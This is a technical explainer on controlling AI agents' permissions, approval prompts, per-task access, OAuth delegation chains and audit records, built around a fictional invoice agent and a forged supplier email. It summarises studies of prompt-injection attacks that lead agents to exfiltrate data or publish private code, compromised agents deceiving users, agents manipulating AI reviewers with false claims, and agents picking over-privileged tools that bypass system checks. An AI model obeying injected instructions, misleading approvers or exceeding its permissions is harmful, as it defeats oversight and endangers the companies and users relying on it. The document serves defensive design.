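Deception by an agent is harder to notice than a request for excessive access. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more easily deceived than other participants.

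#### What should the approver see?

Approval prompts often leave out information the user needs to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

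*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information helps reviewers. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

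| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

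Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Linking them to a consequence may have helped further, but with so few participants the difference could be chance. Reviewers of real requests would also see far fewer harmful ones than these volunteers did, which makes it harder to stay alert.

Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. A second approver helps if the two make different mistakes. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged each command independently, and one refusal were enough to stop it, they would have caught 25% (1 − 0.864²) instead of 13.6%. Two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, so the database owner should check the supplier list and call log directly instead of relying on Priya's description.

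### When the agent writes the justification

An agent can often explain its request faster than a person could, and the explanation may contain what the approver needs. On day 20 the invoice agent might have written, "The supplier has emailed a new account number, so I need to update its record." Priya would then have known that the request began with an email from outside the company, whereas the engineer's error log showed only that the agent had tried to edit a record.

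The agent could also be sincere and still be wrong, because it cannot tell that the email is forged. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents write when handing work over, and found some that stated restrictions nobody had set. Adding the true permission record reduced the errors but only partly corrected a false approval the researchers had planted. An approver should therefore look up the agent's current access instead of accepting its description.

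A wrong explanation does more damage when it is convincing. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that agents' arguments and false claims made AI reviewers more likely to approve requests that the reviewers had grounds to reject. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) advise people who set permissions to plan for the possibility that future AI systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

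Anthropic shows the user's messages and the agent's actions to the model that approves those actions, but withholds the agent's explanations and tool results. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the model became worse at identifying actions that users had not authorised. But without them, it can't check whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

A human approver can still use the agent's explanation, as long as the evidence comes from another source. Hossain and colleagues took their evidence from a recorder that tracks what the agent does and which files it uses, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, the monitor built on these records detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps, so a reviewer would have received no warning of about one in nine.

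For the day-20 request, Priya would get the most useful evidence by calling the supplier on the phone number already in its record, because any number in the email may belong to whoever forged it.

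## Can short-lived permissions for each task replace reviews?

Baselines, drift alerts and periodic reviews all deal with permissions that an agent keeps from one task to the next. Suppose the invented company instead gave the invoice agent a new set of permissions for each run and removed them when the run ended. The agent would have no lasting permissions to drift, and Priya might have nothing to review every 90 days.

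Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody has time to reset a person's access for every task. The best argument for giving agents permissions by task instead is one Noyan points out: an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions as soon as someone assigns the work. Nobody can steal or misuse a credential that the agent never receives, however capable or deceptive the agent is. Permissions for each task would also solve two of the invoice agent's problems. The year-end run could receive access to old purchase orders that ordinary runs lack, and a permission added on day 20 to clear an error would expire when that run finished.

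### Computing permissions from the task

Noyan built a system of this kind, which grants a permission only if it passes three tests:

- The department's role ceiling, a fixed list of what its agents may ever hold, includes the permission.
- A classifier, a small language model that reads the task description, predicts that the task needs it.
- The permission does not complete a prohibited combination, such as reading a database and sending requests to websites. Departments whose written policy allows the combination are exempt.

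The data consisted of 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments, each labeled with which of 15 permissions the task required. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also gave each permission one to three points for risk, and an agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points. The table shows how many of those points each arrangement removed.

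| Arrangement | Risk points removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier alone left an average of 4.9 points per task, of which about 0.5 was excess. At a slightly looser setting, 23% of tasks received at least one permission they didn't need.

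The 84.4% figure overstates the system's benefit because it counts withheld permissions even when the tasks needed them, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role ceiling is a fairer comparison. The classifier removed 78.3% of the risk points that remained under that ceiling. The gain would be smaller for the invoice agent because its approved baseline is already much narrower than a department's ceiling.

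Before running the experiment, Noyan set a standard for live use. The system had to deny needed permissions to fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. At one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, denied needed permissions to only 11% of tasks but gave 42% of tasks permissions they didn't need.

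The prohibitions had no effect in the main test because the classifier never granted a prohibited combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the prohibitions cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both halves of the prohibited pair. Noyan concludes that such rules should take effect when an agent attempts the second action, but did not test this.

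Every task in the data was legitimate, so the experiment tested the system only on honest descriptions, not forged ones. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might do worse in a new one.

### Borrowing access during a task

Noyan's system sets permissions before work starts, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs others. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can get more within limits set by its owner and the security staff. A component outside the agent, called the issuer, grants each addition as a lease. The lease ends when its time runs out, the agent returns the access early, or the agent has used up its budget.

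Each borrowed permission has a weight, w, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for changing data and 9 for administering a system. The agent pays for everything it has borrowed at a rate of

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. It is 1.5 when the session has involved one of the three and 3 when it has involved two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Giving up access does not lower s, because the agent may still retain what it read.

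Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding agent that has to repair a failed software build. The agent borrows read access, finds the fault, borrows write access for six minutes and then returns both, which uses 93 points. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second example, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before it has too few points left for a ninth, and the issuer refuses to let it publish anything. The issuer's ban on combining access to private code with permission to publish prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read.

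These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to show the scheme's behaviour. No AI agent took part, so they are not evidence that the scheme works.

The scheme guarantees a limit on borrowed access if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. A password stored in a tool server would break that condition. The limit is also loose. With the example's budget of 600 points and refill of 5 points a minute, an agent could use up to 900 points in an hour. If each permission used the fewest points possible, that would cover five permissions to change data for the entire hour, and the invoice agent would need only seconds to alter a bank account number. Parkinson and colleagues accept this weakness and recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

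Their scheme also keeps a form of review. If an agent borrows the same permission in a large share of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent doesn't use. Parkinson and colleagues warn that additions that each look reasonable can still add up to excess access.

### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

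Elastic least privilege would work best if agents preferred cheaper access when they could see its price. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without any price. In its 544 scenarios, mentioned earlier, six of 11 models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. In one scenario, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

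The rate of such choices was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made these choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not solve the problem of over-privileged tool choices. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

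In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. They tested a label at the end of each tool's description that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, and the label and instruction together. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

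| What the agent was shown | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although retrying any ordinary one would have worked. The original measure doesn't count this later use, so it can greatly understate the problem. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

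Irrelevant labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use in any model, so the information about privilege made the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool but finished only 19.9% of tasks without extra guidance, because it usually stopped and reported the errors. That counts as a failure to finish in the study, though a company might prefer it.

Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date. The labels in the second study also separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly, which a company's own labels may not do. Even so, the experiments support removing excess access before a task begins rather than relying on the agent not to use it.

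### Limiting combinations of actions

Permissions that a task needs can still be dangerous together. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway that takes account of what an agent has already done in a session. When the session starts, software outside the agent creates a signed record of the task, the permitted actions and resources, and the forbidden combinations. A sub-agent receives only what both its parent's permissions and its own role allow. Before each action, the gateway makes six checks:

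1. The request comes from a known identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the delegated permissions and budgets, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
3. The request belongs to this task and the current version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval.
5. The gateway is able to record the action.
6. The action fits the task declared at the start.

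The invented company could let the invoice agent edit bank details or draft payments in a single session, but not both. Noyan recommended this version of the rule but did not test it.

Muruaga tested the gateway on three public collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken full control of the model. The tests on InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) checked only whether the gateway would allow the attacker's tool.

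| Test | Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Causing direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
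| ASB | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

Most of the direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one action, which the session's permissions allowed. The gateway checks the type of action and the resource, but not details such as the amount or recipient of a payment. It would therefore let the invoice agent draft a payment to a forged account number. It also starts over with each session, so an agent could edit bank details on Tuesday and draft the payment on Wednesday. Muruaga acknowledges both gaps and leaves them to other controls.

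The stealthy attacks that succeeded in ASB used two data-export tools that the test had classified as ordinary writing tools. The gateway's existing rules would have blocked both tools if they had been classified correctly.

The results also depend on a handwritten list of forbidden combinations. Each area of work needed three to nine forbidden pairs, and some also needed a few longer sequences, so the list is short enough to review easily. But a single omission can remove much of its protection. When Muruaga deleted one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

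### Ambiguous tasks and drifting rules

The case for replacing reviews assumes that a task description contains enough information to set the right permissions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents on pairs of cases with identical requests, tools and policies. The two cases differ in a single company record, such as one showing whether a person has consented to the use of their data. The request is authorised in only one of the cases, so a classifier that reads only the request must get one of them wrong. Similarly, "update this supplier's account number" is a legitimate task only after a clerk has confirmed the number by telephone.

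Ordinary requests can also be vague. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checker in Claude Code. Given the users' original wording, the checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. It did better when the permitted scope was stated explicitly, but someone has to write that statement. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that derives permissions from the task and asks the user when the task leaves something unspecified. That brings back approval prompts, which people often accept without reading carefully.

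Even a clear task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's tables, and 3.2% of those from Google's, had two or more minimal sets, none of which was contained in another. For example, an agent can read basic information about a Google database project with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across more services. A person has to decide which risk matters more and put that decision into the rules.

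An attacker who can write the task description can also influence the permissions. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if someone tampered with the description. If the company treated each incoming email as a new task, whoever forged the day-20 email would help choose the agent's permissions. A scheduled run with a fixed description avoids this.

An agent can accumulate excess access during a long task. Surapani and colleagues write that an action valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one step but keeps access to it for the rest of the run. The paper's system revokes that access when the step is complete.

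The most serious objection is that the rules can drift. Suppose the company had used permissions for each task on day 20. The agent would have received the same access-denied error, and the engineer, just as keen to clear it, might have added bank-detail editing to the finance department's ceiling and changed the fixed task description to "process invoices and update supplier records". Every later run would then receive the dangerous permission. Each grant would follow the rules and expire on time, and a program that checked the agent's permissions between runs would find nothing wrong.

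The classifier can change too. Noyan warns that when a company uses an outside provider's model, the provider's updates can change which permissions the classifier grants without the company knowing. A company that runs its own fixed copy avoids this, but has to retrain it when its policies change.

### What does each approach cost?

No published experiment appears to have compared periodic reviews with permissions for each task in the same company. The separate studies measured different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

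| Approach | Legitimate work blocked | Delay | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Baumer's participants wrongly removed about one in nine legitimate permissions | None during a task, but excess access can last for months | A batch of decisions in each cycle |
| Noyan's classifier | 21–23% of tasks lacked a needed permission | Probably less than a second; not measured | A request after each wrongful denial |
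| Elastic least privilege | Not measured | Not measured | One combined request when the budget is too low |
| Bounded Agents | Task completion fell by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points | Under a millisecond in nearly all checks, excluding network time | Writing the rules and approving high-impact actions |

The smaller loss for Bounded Agents applies if a person approves legitimate high-impact actions, and the larger one if the gateway refuses every action that needs approval.

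Software makes each decision quickly, so most of the delay comes from waiting for people to correct its mistakes. Suppose the invented company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day. At Noyan's rate of wrongful denials, 230 tasks would need help. At two minutes each, that would take nearly eight hours of staff time a day. A quarterly review of 300 agents with eight permissions each would involve 2,400 decisions, or 40 hours at a minute per decision. Correcting the classifier's mistakes would reach 40 hours in just over five working days.

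This comparison is least favorable for agents whose tasks vary widely. When an agent repeats the same task, an engineer can correct its permissions once and reuse them. Surapani and colleagues also warn about the opposite problem, in which people tire of repeated requests and choose a broad "remember my approval" option. That option would turn a short-lived permission back into a lasting one.

### Which reviews disappear?

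Short-lived permissions for each task can replace most line-by-line reviews of individual agents. Nobody needs to search for old, unused grants if every grant expires with its task. However, Priya still has to decide whether the agent should exist and whether its purpose has changed. Older systems that can't issue temporary permissions also need ordinary reviews.

The other reviews move up to the rules.

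| What to review | Question for the reviewer | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceilings and owners' limits | Could any agent in this group need this permission? | After each change, and on a schedule |
| Fixed task descriptions | Does the wording still match what the sponsor approved? | After each change |
| Forbidden combinations | Is a dangerous pair missing? | When the company adds a tool |
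| Labels on tools and data | Does the label match what the tool can do? | When a tool or its data changes |
| The classifier | Does it still give the right answers on a fixed set of tasks? | After each new version |
| The issuer | Who can change it, and what is it able to grant? | Most often of all |

The issuer needs the closest attention because it must be able to grant every permission that any agent might use. An attacker who controlled it could obtain any of those permissions without having to deceive an agent.

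Reviewers can test some of these rules instead of relying on judgement. *Aletheia* (2026) examines rules that software projects give to coding agents. Like the earlier test of add-on skills, it runs a task with and without a permission. If the finished work still passes its tests without the permission, the rule is probably broader than necessary, provided the tests cover everything the task requires. When the company can't fix an excessive rule right away, it can follow the practice in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) and keep a record of the gap open until someone narrows the access, adds a missing control or accepts the risk.

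Reviewing rules involves fewer decisions, but each mistake affects more agents. Wrongly adding a permission to the finance department's ceiling may give it to every finance agent, whereas Priya wrongly approving it for the invoice agent gives only that agent excess access. Changes to shared rules should therefore need a second approver, even when they look minor.

The invoice agent does nearly the same work every day, so it doesn't need a classifier. The company could attach Priya's approved baseline to the scheduled run, issue those permissions when the run starts and remove them when it ends. She would review the baseline when someone proposed changing it or the agent's purpose. The year-end check would have a separate list of permissions.

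## How is an action tied to an agent, a session and a person?

Issuing permissions for each run limits what the invoice agent can do, but it doesn't show afterwards who did what. Suppose that on day 22 Priya removes the agent's right to edit bank details, and staff then find that a supplier's account number changed on day 20. They need to know which program made the change, in which run, on whose authority, and why the system allowed it.

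### When different actors look the same

The supplier database might hold only this entry:

```
day 20, 10:31   finance-service   updated supplier 310
```

If the invoice agent shares the account "finance-service" with other programs, this entry doesn't show which of them made the change.

A borrowed login is worse, because the entry names the wrong actor. If an engineer had set up the agent with a clerk's login, the database would show the clerk editing the record. The clerk couldn't disprove it, and could also blame the agent for edits the clerk did make. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that logs often show an agent's request as if the user had made it directly. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists shared accounts and borrowed logins as common mistakes. It recommends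 a dedicated role for each type of agent, and an organisation policy that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people.

Popular software for building agents leaves this work to developers. For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three traced an agent's authority back to a person or kept a tamper-evident audit trail. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, but they point out that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

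### How a program proves its identity

The remedy starts with workload identity, an identity that belongs to a running program. A password is a poor basis for one, because the program has to store it somewhere and anyone who copies it can pose as the program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that relies on checks of the running program instead. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues an identity:

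1. An administrator registers the invoice agent with a central server and lists properties its process must have, such as the system account it runs under.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On AWS, for example, it presents an identity document, and the server asks AWS to confirm it.
3. The server signs credentials for the programs registered to that machine and sends them to the helper.
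4. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
6. If they match the registration, the helper hands over the agent's credential.

The credential is a short-lived certificate or token that contains a name such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent`. The software replaces it automatically. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can present it as their own.

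Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They require each agent to have exactly one such identifier and advise against fixed API keys, which are usually long-lived and don't establish who is using them. They also forbid giving the language model any access to credentials, so that a forged email cannot cause it to reveal one. Their text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and was continuing it under a new name.

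The host software has to create a separate identifier for each run, because a workload identity doesn't distinguish one session from another. SPIFFE treats all running copies of a program with the same configuration and purpose as one workload, so two copies of the invoice agent working on Tuesday morning can share a name.

An agent's name may also stay the same when its behaviour changes. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current methods authenticate an agent's "container", not its model, its instructions or what it will do next. If an engineer rewrites the invoice agent's instructions, its credential can remain valid under the same name. The audit record therefore needs a version number that changes whenever the model, instructions or tool list changes.

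### Impersonation and delegation

When Priya asks the agent to do something, other systems need to identify both of them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), a published internet standard, defines two ways to pass her authority to the agent. With impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only Priya, so the service receiving it cannot tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both.

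Suppose that on day 19 Priya asks the invoice agent whether a supplier's record is complete, and the agent starts a sub-agent called supplier-check to look. Delegation then works as follows:

1. The invoice agent sends two tokens to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The subject token represents Priya and the actor token represents the agent.
2. The server checks both. Priya's token may contain a "may_act" entry that names who is allowed to act for her.
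3. The server issues a new token that names Priya and the invoice agent.
4. Supplier-check exchanges that token for another, using its own credential as the actor token.

The last token might look like this once decoded, with names shortened and the signature left out:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "aud":   "supplier-database",
  "exp":   1790157900,
  "scope": "supplier.read",
  "sub":   "priya",
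  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-check",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four lines give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, the expiry time and the permission. The top-level "sub" (subject) identifies Priya, whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, supplier-check, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the invoice agent. Older actors are nested deeper, so the delegation ran from Priya to the invoice agent to supplier-check.

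In the midnight run, the agent acts on its own behalf and not at a user's request, so "sub" identifies the agent and there is no "act" entry. Priya is still its sponsor, but the token does not identify her. The company should look up the sponsor at the time of each action and store the name in the record, because by the time of an investigation the directory might list Priya's successor.

#### Gaps in the chain

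A company can follow the standard and still lose track of who acted. An agent that sends only Priya's token gets an impersonation token. If it also sends its own token, the authorization server determines whether the new token names both Priya and the agent. An engineer should decode some of the server's tokens and check who appears in them.

An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Priya's original token is cancelled, supplier-check's token may keep working until it expires. South calls the problem of passing a cancellation down such a chain largely unsolved, and suggests limiting how many operations each credential allows.

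According to Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the token exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking them over several exchanges. Otsuka and colleagues report that NIST's agent-identity project also treats the lack of a standard format for chains of actors as an obstacle to adoption.

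In a draft proposal by Prasad and colleagues, the authorization server creates an identifier when a task starts and keeps it through every exchange. In the stronger versions, each actor also signs its own step, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the server alone. But if the invoice agent started three sub-agents, each token would show only its own branch, and an investigator would have to piece the branches together from the logs.

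#### The same people under different labels

Systems also differ in where they put each name. In a pattern AWS describes for Cognito, its login service, the agent signs in as itself and sends the user's token as extra information. A custom function verifies the user's token and adds the user's name to the agent's token.

| Information | RFC 8693 delegation | AWS's Cognito pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The user, Priya | `sub` | `onBehalfOf` |
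| The current agent | `sub` inside the outer `act` | `sub` |
| Earlier agents | Nested `act` entries | No standard place |

A search for "sub = priya" would find the actions that agents took for her under the first format but miss those under the second. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another IETF draft, confirms that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

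Before storing a record, the company should therefore translate each format into common "user" and "current agent" fields. It should also keep the relevant original entries in case the translation is wrong, but not the whole token, because anyone who read the log could use the token until it expired.

### The confused deputy

The invoice agent would be a confused deputy if it let a clerk who has no right to read the invoice mailbox read it through the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a confused deputy as a program that confuses its authority to act with the caller's choice of what to act on. The mail service allows the clerk's request if the token identifies only the agent, but it can check the clerk's rights and refuse if the token also identifies the clerk.

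Tallam extends this to longer chains. The authority of the last agent is whatever every party in the chain is allowed to do:

authority = user's rights ∩ first agent's rights ∩ sub-agent's rights

Priya may read and edit supplier records, the invoice agent may read them and draft payments, and supplier-check may only read them. Reading is the only right all three share, so supplier-check's token should allow only that.

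The supplier database cannot work this out from the nested names, because Jones and colleagues require a service to decide using only the token's top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information. The authorization server therefore has to calculate the overlap before it issues each token and write the result into "scope".

A log can show a complete delegation chain even if the server never limits the permissions passed on. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. Muruaga likewise notes that recording a chain does not narrow the permissions at each step. If the server copied all of Priya's rights into the token for the sub-agent supplier-check, the log would still name everyone correctly, but the sub-agent could edit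 bank details.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared two ways of passing tokens between agents in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed along one broad token, an attacker who controlled a sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions. When a component outside the agents narrowed each token to its task, the attacker could take an average of 1.5 actions across 2,000 random scenarios. That average is low because the simulated tasks were small, so it doesn't predict the benefit for a real company. With narrowed tokens, though, the number of actions the attacker could take depended on the task and not on the size of the system.

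Checking the user's rights doesn't protect against the forged email. The sender doesn't appear in any token, and the midnight run has no user to check. If Priya had asked the agent to work through the mailbox, the system would check her rights, and as a manager she may well be allowed to edit bank details. The company still needs a limit on the action itself, such as the list of confirmed account numbers described earlier.

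An agent that serves a group creates another difficulty. Suppose three people discuss an invoice with the agent in its chat channel. The company could treat whoever sent the latest request as the user, but everyone in the channel would see the answer, including people who lack that person's access rights. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared this way.

### What should each record contain?

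AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends logging a fixed set of named fields, because free text is hard to search. The basic fields are the time, a trace identifier, the agent, the session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. An investigator would also want to know whose authority the agent used and what permitted the action. The table shows a fuller record for Priya's request and for the change on day 20.

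| Field | Supplier lookup for Priya | Bank-details change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Day 19, 14:06:11 | Day 20, 10:31:04 |
| Request identifier | R-5108 | R-5213 |
| Correlation identifier | C-640 | C-655 |
| Agent and version | Supplier-check, version 3 | Invoice agent, version 8 |
| Session | 1902 | 1941 |
| User | Priya | None; an email started the task |
| Sponsor | Priya | Priya |
| Delegation chain | Priya → invoice agent → supplier-check | None; the agent acted on its own behalf |
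| Tool | Read supplier record | Edit supplier record |
| Arguments | Supplier 310 | Supplier 310; hash of the new account number |
| Policy version | 11 | 12 |
| Approval reference | Baseline version 1 | None |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outcome | Record returned | Account number changed |

The user and the sponsor need separate fields, even though Priya fills both in the first example. If a clerk had made the request, the clerk would be the user and Priya would still be the sponsor.

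The policy version and approval reference link an action to the decision that permitted it. One weakness of the Model Context Protocol, according to Otsuka and colleagues, is that its tool requests carry no verifiable link to the user's consent or the policy check behind them. A program could also search for every change to bank details that the system allowed without an approval reference, and it would find the day-20 change immediately.

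Storing the full arguments makes an investigation easier but copies sensitive data into the log. AWS recommends removing personal data before it reaches storage, because afterwards every reader's access to the log raises a data-protection concern. Storing a hash instead is a compromise that keeps an account number out of the log but lets investigators who suspect a particular number hash it and compare the result with the logged hash.

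However, an ordinary hash does little to protect a short number. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer could hash all of them in about a minute. The company should use a keyed hash, which also requires a secret, and store the secret separately from the log.

### Following a task across agents and companies

A session identifier covers one run, but a single task may pass through several sessions and agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* also uses a trace identifier and a correlation identifier. Monitoring software generates the trace identifier and attaches it to a request as the request moves between connected systems. The application generates the correlation identifier and passes it along with every message.

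Suppose the invoice agent leaves a proposed change in a queue and another agent collects it an hour later. The monitoring software often starts a new trace when the second agent picks up the message, which breaks the link between the two agents' actions. The correlation identifier still connects them because it is part of the message. AWS warns against generating new trace identifiers at each boundary and recommends including both the trace identifier and the correlation identifier in every message between agents.

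Traces are also a poor substitute for an audit trail, because companies often store only a sample of them to save money. AWS advises storing every trace for security-critical operations and sampling the routine ones. A company that relied on traces would have to decide in advance which operations are security-critical, and it might class reading an email as routine.

Work that crosses into another organisation is harder to trace. Suppose the invoice agent asks a supplier's agent to confirm an invoice. Each company can see only its own logs, and South notes that workload identities such as SPIFFE's don't naturally extend to an organisation that can't see the other's systems. The companies could agree to pass a shared correlation identifier, sign their messages and each keep a record of what they sent and received. They could then compare the two sets of records in a dispute.

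The identifier doesn't prove who sent a message, since anyone who sees it can copy it into another one. Auditors establish the sender from the signature and use the identifier only to find which records to compare. South also warns that the traceability that auditors need can let outsiders build a profile of a person's activity across services. A random identifier for each task, with no name or account number in it, reduces that risk.

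### Who should write the record, and when?

If the agent wrote its own audit records, a forged email that misled it about a payment could also mislead it about what to record. The agent might also leave out a failed attempt it considered unimportant. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record each request without relying on the agent's account. South recommends logging there because the gateway already reads the credential to decide whether to allow the request, so it can record both the user and the agent.

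The gateway records only what passes through it. If a tool server has its own password for the supplier database, it can make changes there that the gateway doesn't record. Agents that operate a web browser are especially hard to track because they click the same buttons as a person. South considers their actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

An older database may accept only a simple key, so a gateway has to exchange the agent's detailed token for one. The database then records only the gateway's account, so the gateway should also send its request identifier for the database to store. If the database has no field for the identifier, staff have to match entries by time and content, which becomes unreliable when several requests arrive together.

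The timing of the record matters as well. If the gateway wrote it only after the action, a crash in between could leave a changed bank account and no record. If it wrote only beforehand, nobody could tell whether the change took place. The gateway should do both:

1. Check the request and decide whether to allow it.
2. Store a record of the intended action, including the decision.
3. Send the request to the tool, but only if the record is safely stored.
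4. Add a second entry with the outcome, under the same request identifier.

The second entry should not overwrite the first, since an investigator may need to see both. Comparing them with the database's own log reveals several kinds of failure.

| Intended action recorded | Outcome recorded | Change in the database | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The normal case |
| Yes | No | Yes | The gateway failed after the change |
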